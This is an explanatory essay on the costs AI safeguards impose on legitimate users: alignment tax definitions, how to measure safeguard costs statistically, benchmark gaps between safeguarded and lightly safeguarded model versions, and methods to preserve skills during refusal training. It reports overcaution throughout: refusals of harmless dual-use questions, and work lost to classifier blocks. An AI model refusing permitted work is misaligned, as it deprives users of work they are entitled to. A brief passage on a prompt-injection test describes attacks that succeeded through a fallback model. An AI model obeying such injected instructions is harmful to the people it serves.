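# What AI safeguards cost legitimate users, and whether that cost can be avoided

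## Where safeguards act and what they can take away

AI safeguards are measures that developers add to an AI model, or to the service built around it, to prevent harmful use or make the model's output traceable. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and a hidden statistical mark in the text it writes. Developers have been adding more safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific assessment with advisers from 30 countries.

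The same measures can hinder people with harmless purposes. A safeguard's collateral cost is the burden it places on legitimate use: lost ability, lost access, worse answers, or added expense and delay. The kind of burden depends a good deal on the stage of a model's development at which the safeguard acts.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which are not written by hand and hold everything the model has learned.

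The model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model can continue a text, but it has not been trained specifically to answer requests.

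That comes with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers may give the model good answers to imitate. They may also have people rate its answers and then reward the model for the kind the raters preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

When someone uses the finished model, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Some developers keep the weights private and offer access through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

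### From the training data to the choice of words

Data filtering acts earliest. Before pretraining, the developer removes documents that would teach the model something dangerous, such as papers on making a virus more transmissible. If the filter removes too much, restoring the lost knowledge is expensive because it takes more training and perhaps another pretraining run.

Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training all change the model's weights. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, which changes its behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge. The developer trains the model to perform worse on a forget set (the data whose influence should be removed) while keeping its performance steady on a retain set (the data on which it should do as well as before). Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a harmful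 ability suppressed even after someone else trains the weights further. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

Classifiers are programs separate from the main model, often smaller models themselves, that read the request, the answer or both and estimate whether the content is harmful. The service can then block the exchange or hand the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. A classifier is part of the system built around the main model, and it leaves that model's weights unchanged. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

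Text watermarks act at the last step, sampling. The software uses a secret key to favor some possible next tokens over others, so that someone with the key can later test whether a passage came from the model. Bengio and colleagues class watermarking as monitoring after deployment, which is when detection happens, but any harm to the text occurs while the model is writing it.

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of whatever the developer did to the data and the weights, including any gaps and refusals, but does not get the developer's classifiers. A customer of a closed service may face every kind of safeguard at once. Developers layer safeguards so that one catches what another misses, a strategy known as defence in depth, but wrongly blocked requests also add up across the layers. If three layers each stopped 2% of legitimate requests, and their errors were unrelated,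 together they would stop nearly 6%.

### Why harmless work gets caught

An engineer at a waterworks might ask how far a cloud of chlorine would drift if a storage cylinder burst on a still night, so that she can draw an evacuation zone. Someone who meant to burst the cylinder would want the same answer and could ask for it in the same words. Knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. Programming is the large commercial example. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users and also useful for attacking computer systems.

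A safeguard that relies only on the text of the engineer's question must serve both her and the attacker or neither. A data filter can't use even the question, because it acts months before anyone asks one. To tell the engineer from the attacker, a service needs information from outside the text, such as proof that she works where she says she does. Trusted access applies this idea by loosening safeguards for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

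Many other refusals are mistakes. A chatbot that will not say how to kill the weeds in a driveway is probably reacting to the word "kill". Developers can correct errors like that without giving up any protection, since the answer is of no use to an attacker, but they cannot treat the chlorine question the same way. Any figure for the burden a safeguard places on legitimate users includes both kinds of refusal, and how much of that burden better engineering could remove depends heavily on the proportion that are mistakes.

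### Four kinds of loss

"Capability loss" is the usual phrase for all of this, and it runs together four things that a user would experience quite differently.

A safeguard may leave the model unable to do a task. For example, a beekeeper might ask which garden pesticides are most dangerous to bees and get a confident wrong answer from a model that has seen too little toxicology. Rewording the question or proving good intentions does not help, because the knowledge is missing or damaged. Data filtering and unlearning are likely causes, since they target knowledge directly and may also damage related knowledge. Tamper-resistant training can cause the same loss, as can refusal training to a lesser degree, since fine-tuning for one purpose changes weights that the model also uses for others.

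A service may also refuse a task that the model could do, as when a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets a refusal. Declining legitimate requests is called over-refusal, and it comes mainly from refusal training and classifiers. The model still has the ability, so a differently worded question may well get an answer.

Third, the user may get a worse answer. For example, someone with a headache might ask how much paracetamol is safe after a few drinks and get three paragraphs of caution with no dose. With nothing to compare the reply to, the user may never know that a better answer existed. Refusal training can cause this, a fallback does so almost by design, and a watermark may do so if it changes the wording the model would otherwise have used.

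Some direct evidence suggests that vaguer answers are a separate loss from refusals. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, made a second version of each of four open-weight models by removing the internal feature that drives refusal. They gave both versions the same harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, in English and five other languages, and another AI model picked the more helpful answer of each pair. On the hardest set of questions, differences in helpfulness closely followed differences in refusals. On two easier sets, the original, safety-trained versions refused hardly more often in most settings, and refusals could not explain much of the measured loss. When both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how usable the information was and how much it covered. Counting only refusals would have missed these losses, though they could be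 small, because the study measured how often one answer was preferred and not by how much.

The remaining loss is money or time. Classifiers are the usual cause, since they run on every request, including harmless ones. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot takes an extra second to reply because a classifier checks each message first, and the shop pays for the computing. Identity checks for trusted access cause much longer delays, perhaps days before a user can ask the first question.

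Developers can exchange one of these losses for another. A fallback replaces a refusal with a weaker answer. A slower, more careful second classifier reduces wrongful refusals but adds to the cost. A fall in refusals may therefore mean that users are better off, or only that they now bear a different loss that is harder to see.

### The alignment tax

Researchers were discussing the burden of making AI safe before chatbots began refusing requests, and their term for it, "alignment tax", is still the most common one. An aligned AI system is, roughly, one that does what people want and avoids harm. The idea began as a claim about development time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared a careful project to build an advanced AI with one that cuts every corner, and proposed that the careful one would take at least 50% longer or two years longer,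 whichever was less. He drew analogies from engineering, noting for example that rockets would be far cheaper if explosions were acceptable.

Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano's version concerned ability rather than time. He described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

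Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made small models noticeably worse and the two largest ones better. On a test of predicting words in passages of text, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, although trivial formatting changes affected those scores far more. They therefore described the effects as "taxes/bonuses". A prompt is about the lightest intervention possible, and they warned that heavier ones might reduce performance more.

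In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI defined the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model". They argued that it matters because developers may not adopt a method with a high tax, and users will have a motive to prefer unaligned models that perform better.

Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, then divided alignment taxes into performance taxes, development taxes (researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to its old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though by his own rule it should be 30%, since only three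 of the four answers are extra. This measure works well for a model that has become somewhat less reliable, but badly for one that has lost a piece of knowledge or declines every time, because further attempts may never produce the answer.

Leike also counted restrictions on legitimate use as a performance tax. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder, while competitors with fewer safeguards gained wider adoption. He acknowledged that the products differed in other ways. His example broadened "performance" to include a service's restrictions as well as a model's abilities.

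The term's meaning has since widened further. LessWrong's wiki entry *alignment tax* counts developer time, computing and reduced performance, and gives "safety tax" as another name. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the difficulty of implementing a method. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies the term to aligned models giving more uniform answers, which matters to anyone who gauges a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and looking for disagreement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" bring, but whether it does should be tested by experiment, not assumed in the definition. Leike had already allowed for a negative tax, and the larger models of Askell and colleagues seem to have had one on programming.

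*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most careful recent definition of the alignment tax, and one of the narrowest. It defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, and treats it as one part of a wider "alignment burden" that can be measured in other resources. Fixing the target matters because a safeguard that protects very little can easily leave capability almost unchanged. Collateral cost, by contrast, excludes what developers spend unless the expense or delay reaches users, and includes refusals and slow replies that a test of the model's ability would not detect.

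### The Pareto frontier

Most safeguards can be made stricter or looser. A classifier, for example, scores each request, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the service blocks it. If classifier A blocks 90% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones, and classifier B blocks the same 90% but only 1% of legitimate requests, the developer has no reason to keep A, at least if both cost the same to run. A classifier C that blocked 99% of harmful requests and 4% of legitimate ones would also be better than A on both measures. But it would block more requests of both kinds than B, so the choice between B and C would depend on how much harm the extra protection prevents.

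The Pareto frontier is the set of settings that no available alternative beats in this way. On the frontier, a developer can increase safety only by giving up capability or access, and vice versa, while off it they can improve one without reducing the others. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, describes the frontier as the greatest gain in safety possible for a given change in capability, and derives its shape mathematically under certain assumptions.

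Saying that a safeguard "trades off" against usefulness may mean that a product, at its current setting, takes something away from its users, which is often true and often fixable. It may also mean that even the best possible method would have to take something away. Experiments can measure the frontier, meaning the most usefulness achievable at each level of safety, only for methods that have been tried, and a better method moves it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* likewise cautions that its measurements of how safety costs grow with a model's capability describe current methods, not a fixed property of a risk.

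## How to measure what a safeguard costs

In a sound measurement, the tester runs one model with and without the safeguard on the same questions, then reports the difference with a margin of error. To compare two safeguards, the tester must also adjust them to protect equally well. Published figures often fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Choosing the comparison

The two versions should differ only in the safeguard. This is easy with a classifier or a watermark, because the developer can switch it off. Safeguards that change the weights are harder to isolate. Refusal training also gives a model more training overall, and the same amount of training on unrelated data, such as recipes, might have changed its scores too. A fair test would give the comparison model an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning. For data filtering, the developer needs a second pretraining run on the unfiltered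 data, which for a large model costs about as much as the first. Comparing different companies' products is cheaper, but the products differ in too many other ways, as Leike admitted about DALL·E 2 and its competitors.

Both versions should run under the settings that users get. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, Miller (2024) warns against lowering the temperature (the setting for how random the model's sampling is) just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot average away.

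The questions should include the legitimate work that the safeguard is likely to hinder. Refusal benchmarks use harmless requests that sound dangerous, and unlearning studies use questions close to the material the model is meant to forget. A general test of history, law and arithmetic may contain almost nothing that a biology classifier would flag.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions without a safeguard and gets 1,420 right, or 71%. With the safeguard it gets 1,380 right, or 69%. The following table sorts the questions by what happened to each.

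| | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without safeguard** | 1,330 | 90 |
| **Wrong without safeguard** | 50 | 530 |

The safeguard turned 90 answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, a net loss of 40 out of 2,000 questions, or 2.0 percentage points. To find the margin of error, we can score each question +1 if its answer became wrong, −1 if it became right and 0 if neither happened. The average score is 0.02, and the variance is 140/2,000 − 0.02², or 0.0696. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average, is √(0.0696/2,000), or 0.59 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.8 to 3.2 points. The loss is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

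Now suppose each version had answered its own random set of 2,000 questions. At about 70% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 1.02 points, the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/2,000. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.45 points, so the 95% interval is 2.0 plus or minus 2.8. This interval includes zero, so the tester would miss the loss. Matching the paired test's precision this way would take about 12,000 questions per version.

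Pairing helps because both versions tend to find the same questions hard. If A and B are the two average scores, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the last term, the covariance, grows with the agreement between the versions. An unpaired analysis leaves it out. In the example the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.83, and pairing removes about five-sixths of the variance. Two versions of one model should agree more than two unrelated models do, so safeguards are a particularly good subject for this method.

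Sampling alone changes some answers from run to run, so the 90 broken answers cannot all be attributed to the safeguard. Chandrahas (2026), who presents a software library for such comparisons in *evalci*, notes that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the gap reported between two models. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and repetition shrinks only the second. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 1, asking everything twice cuts the variance of its score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing and repetition together let a controlled experiment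 detect differences several times smaller, which matters when the loss is only one or two points.

A tester can also check the whole procedure by comparing the model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test, in which both sets of answers come from the same model, so the true difference is zero. If the analysis finds a loss more often than its error rate allows, the margins of error are too narrow. The paper cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. One cause is treating related questions as independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

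Small tests create the opposite problem, since a developer may find no significant loss and announce that there is none. Suppose that on 500 questions, 18 answers get worse and 18 get better. The measured loss is zero, but the 95% interval is plus or minus 2.4 points, so a real loss of 2 points is still quite possible. To claim that a safeguard causes almost no loss, the tester should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and then show that the data rule out a loss that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance and calls them equivalence bounds.

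### Equal protection

In a matched-strength comparison, the tester compares the burden on legitimate users only at settings where the safeguards protect equally well. Otherwise, a weak safeguard could seem less burdensome just because it protects less. For two classifiers, the tester adjusts each one's threshold until both block, say, 95% of the same harmful requests, then runs both on the same set of harmless requests. Unlearning has no threshold to adjust after training, so the tester has to train several versions of different strengths and compare those that resist attack about equally well.

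The measured share of attacks blocked also has a margin of error. If a classifier blocks 95% of 200 attacks, the margin is about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so two classifiers that seem equally protective may not be. The attacks also need to be good. If they are all crude, a weak safeguard and a strong one will both stop nearly everything, and the weak one will look better because it interferes less with legitimate users.

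A lower false-positive rate can mean that a classifier is more accurate or just more lenient. Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, produce 60% fewer false positives than before. To tell which change explains the drop, a reader would also need the share of attacks that each version stops. The figure also depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for this more capable model, so the classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline requests. A security engineer whose legitimate request falls inside that margin still gets no answer, but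 the refusal may not count as a false positive under this definition.

Testers should measure protection on the whole service, including any fallback. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses one of Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The safeguards sent 64% of requests to a less capable model, and every successful attack came through that model's answers. None came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. The flagged requests were probably the more dangerous ones, so these figures don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. But a test of the classifier alone would have counted every flagged request as a stopped attack, including those that succeeded against the less capable model.

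### Averages and fields

Imagine a service that wrongly refuses 0.05% of all its traffic, or 500 requests in every million. That looks negligible. If all 500 come from a field that makes up 1% of traffic, however, they come out of only 10,000 requests, and that field loses 5% of its work. For a virologist it would mean one refusal in every twenty questions, while most other users would never see one. (The 1% share is for illustration.)

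An ordinary test would miss this. If its questions followed the same proportions as the traffic, a set of 2,000 would contain 20 from the affected field, and the expected loss would be one question. Measuring a 5% refusal rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 questions from that field alone. The tester should therefore collect far more questions from exposed fields than their share of traffic, report each field separately, and weight the results by traffic only when computing the overall average. The tester should also measure the relevant kind of loss, because a fluency check could pass medical text in which watermarking has damaged the facts.

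Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, soon after its launch in June 2026. The model returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier that sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after on Mercor's own benchmarks. The software engineering score fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in the half of the test that involves debugging from the records that running software produces, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on the other half, which involves connecting software systems together, fell by 2 points. On a separate benchmark of professional-services work, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%.

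The same change would therefore have affected a consultant and an engineer looking for a fault very differently. However, Mercor gives no margin of error for the coding results, and a comparison over time is weaker than a side-by-side one because something else may have changed between runs. paddo reports that another tester's rerun suggested the weights were unchanged and a classifier was handing over the hardest tasks, which supports Mercor's explanation. Both of Mercor's runs had safeguards on, so the 10 points measure the loss from tightening the safeguards and exclude any loss the looser ones already caused.

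Reporting many fields raises the risk of false alarms. A tester who examines 20 fields at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to show a significant change by chance. Chandrahas gives an example of the general problem from a public ranking of nine language models, where three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs. A tester can avoid much of this risk by naming the fields of concern before looking at the results.

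### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells two models with identical weights, Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic tested both on the same benchmark, so comparing their results comes close to the experiment described above.

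The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, a gap of 5.1 points. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Anthropic says the benchmark emphasises computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Much of the loss was therefore probably on tasks unrelated to hacking, although the benchmark may also include a few security tasks.

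Some of the 5-point gap could be luck rather than an effect of safeguards. Fable 5.1 made 15 attempts at each task and Mythos 5.1 made 10, and Anthropic puts the standard error of each score at 1.6 to 2 points. Combining 1.6 and 2 gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 10, so the true loss on these tasks could be much smaller or larger than 5 points. paddo concludes from the two-point errors that "the gap is real", which is likely but not certain, because the interval starts near 0.

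Anthropic's standard errors are also close to what the simple formula gives if all 990 attempts by Fable 5.1, or all 660 by Mythos 5.1, count as independent. Treating the attempts as independent probably overstates how much the scores would vary if the same 66 tasks were rerun, since a model will solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, but it probably understates the uncertainty about other tasks of the same kind. On a similar benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, Anthropic gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and says that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks rather than the runs. Each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task is worth 1.5 points, so the whole gap amounts to losing three or four tasks outright, and a different set of 66 tasks could easily have included only one such task or as many as eight.

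Other pairs of scores support the same conclusion. Anthropic tested the June models on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.2*, its product page for the model released in November, gives one score for each model in the newest pair.

| Models | Benchmark | Fable | Mythos | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 88% | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 45% | 3 |
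| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 |

Mythos scored higher every time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain all four gaps. Their sizes are harder to interpret. The November gap is well within the noise that Anthropic reported for that benchmark in September, and the tasks differ, so it doesn't establish that the safeguards had come to lower scores less.

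None of these gaps includes the effect of refusal training, because any change it made to the weights is the same in Fable and Mythos. The comparison measures only the effects of the classifiers and of what happens after they intervene.

### Scoring a blocked task

When a safeguard stops a model in the middle of a test, the tester has to decide how to score the task. The tester can give it a zero because the model did not finish, or let a fallback model finish and count its result. The tester can also leave out every flagged task, which gives an estimate of the model's ability on the remaining tasks.

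The way an evaluation scores interrupted attempts can more than double the measured cost of a safeguard. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. With those attempts counted, the score was 84.3%, or 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If Anthropic had scored them as zero, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, at least 8.9 points below Mythos 5. Customers whose software automatically passes flagged requests to the fallback model get something like the first result, while those who have not set this up get a refusal.

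*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that the independent tester Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one including the fallback's answers and one counting refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

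The fallback seems to have reduced performance very little on GPQA Diamond, because Mythos 5 scored only 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. But Anthropic considers that benchmark too easy to separate its newest models. A weaker model is a good substitute on questions it can also answer, and the loss appears on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks that safeguards had diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. For the same reason, anyone who leaves out the flagged tasks should compare other models only on the remaining ones, as the test's evaluators did.

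Scoring rules also affect comparisons between successive models. Zeeb reports that Fable 5 received a zero wherever safeguards intervened on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Its successor, Fable 5.1, raised the score from 17.1% to 31.4%, but some of that increase may have come from removing zeros rather than from greater ability. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, both models received zeros for interrupted tasks. On other benchmarks, Opus 4.8 completed flagged cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed flagged biology tasks. The scores listed for "Fable 5.1" can therefore include the work of three models under two scoring rules. Readers could interpret these scores if the developer reported, for each benchmark, the score under each rule and the share of tasks on which safeguards intervened.

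Outside evaluators, unlike Anthropic, could not run the basic comparison on Fable 5 because Mythos 5 was not publicly available. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, so evaluators had almost no answers from it to score on biology and cybersecurity questions, where Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had done the work. Even Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the task.

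Some of the obstacles were unrelated to refusals. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would not expose its private questions on those terms. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out, Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so an outsider's score may describe a service that has already changed.

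## Training a model to refuse

Refusal training can make a model less useful to legitimate users in two ways. It may weaken skills such as arithmetic and translation, which depend on the weights that the training changes. It can also teach the model to refuse requests that contain words such as "toxin" or "exploit", even though many of those requests are harmless.

Newer training methods have made the loss of skill small, at least in models of modest size. Wrongful refusals remain common in biology and cybersecurity, although tests from 2026 suggest that many come from filters around the model rather than from its training.

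### How the training works

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each and train the model to imitate the refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also teach refusal, and is more flexible. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The main model then answered many more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To teach refusal this way, a developer can ask the raters to rank a refusal above a harmful answer.

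Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT, which they built from OpenAI's GPT-3 using human ratings, to refuse harmful instructions. Their raters put helpfulness first during training, and the finished model usually followed such instructions. The researchers were considering refusals for later versions, but warned that "models could over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions". They had already seen a similar problem with hedging, where InstructGPT sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one. They suspected that this came partly from their instructions to raters to reward humility.

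### What the training does to other skills

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the feedback training, using eight times as many pretraining examples as feedback examples. This reduced the losses on every test, and the model did better than GPT-3 on one that involves choosing a likely ending for a passage. It still did worse in reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues had not trained InstructGPT to refuse, so these losses came from feedback training in general.

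In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked its other abilities during training. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined, so testing it only early in training could have shown a gain.

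The largest losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the working was always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the examples contained lengthy reasoning about each request before the answer. They then tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

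| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Science questions right | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | Science questions right | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | Science questions right | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

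Training on DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but much worse at science. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, well below the 65.2% its parent model scored before any reasoning training. But five passes through 1,000 examples with the same one sentence of reasoning may also have taught the models to cut their reasoning short. If so, much of the damage came from the format of the examples, and training on equally short answers to harmless questions would have caused it too. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

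The results for SafeChain are more mixed. LIMO32B lost 8 points on the science questions and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, but it still gave harmful answers to 42% of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so the training text resembled its own. Some of the other losses rest on very few questions. For example, s1.1-32B's fall from 40% to 30% on a contest of 30 mathematics problems amounts to three problems. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

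They used only imitation of fixed examples, and they caution that reinforcement learning might give different results. Some later work has used reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a three-stage method to avoid the loss of reasoning ability. The model first learns to reason about safety from examples. The developer then selects training requests of moderate difficulty and finishes with reinforcement learning, using several rewards that can be checked automatically.

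### Three ways to protect the old skills

Averaging the weights is the simplest remedy. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before the feedback training and blends it with the trained version, one weight at a time:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × trained weight.

If training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.50. Averaging needs no further training, so the developer can try many values of α and keep the one with the best balance. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising large changes to the weights and several other methods. At almost any level of reward, averaging preserved more of the old skills. It also beat InstructGPT's remedy, which is to replay pretraining text, on two of three benchmarks, even when they replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as feedback data. They think replay did poorly because even that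 much text was only about 0.01% of what the model had originally learned from.

Lin and colleagues argue that blending the two models works because they rely on partly different features of the text, and the blend can use both. The benefit should be greatest where different tasks share features, as they probably do in the early layers, which handle basic matters such as representing words. When the researchers averaged only those layers, both the reward and the scores on other tasks improved. They then developed a version of the method that uses a different α for each part of the network.

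Low-rank updates limit how the weights can change. Suppose one layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers. The developer freezes them and trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplying the thin grids gives a full-sized correction to add to the frozen weights, but training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. This rules out most possible changes, whether or not they are harmful. In Lin and colleagues' tests, low-rank updates reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward, and averaging generally gave a better trade-off between the two.

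Null-space projection does single out the harmful changes. A layer multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has weights 3 and 5, and its second input is always zero for ordinary text. For the input (2, 0), it produces 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6. Changing the second weight from 5 to −1 still gives 6. But if a harmful request produces the input (2, 1), the same change moves the output from 11 to 5. The developer can therefore change how the model handles that request without changing how it handles ordinary text.

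Real inputs are less tidy, so Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for suitable changes in each layer as follows:

1. They run 1,000 samples of general questions, mathematics and code through the model and record the layer's inputs as a table K.
2. They find the directions in which those inputs hardly vary from zero. These make up, approximately, the null space of K.
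3. At every step of safety training, they compute the change to the weights W that would most improve safety, and keep only the part of it, Δ, that lies in those directions.

ΔK is then close to zero, so (W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK ≈ WK, and the layer's output for the recorded inputs barely changes. The calculation preserves the output for other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the recorded ones.

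Niu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that got harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama3-8B. Most scores on seven general benchmarks fell by less than 1 point or rose. Niu and colleagues put the largest loss at 2.67%, but their results table shows a slightly larger one, from 96.15% to 93.23%, in Llama's score for following instructions. No score in mathematics or coding fell by more than 0.7 points.

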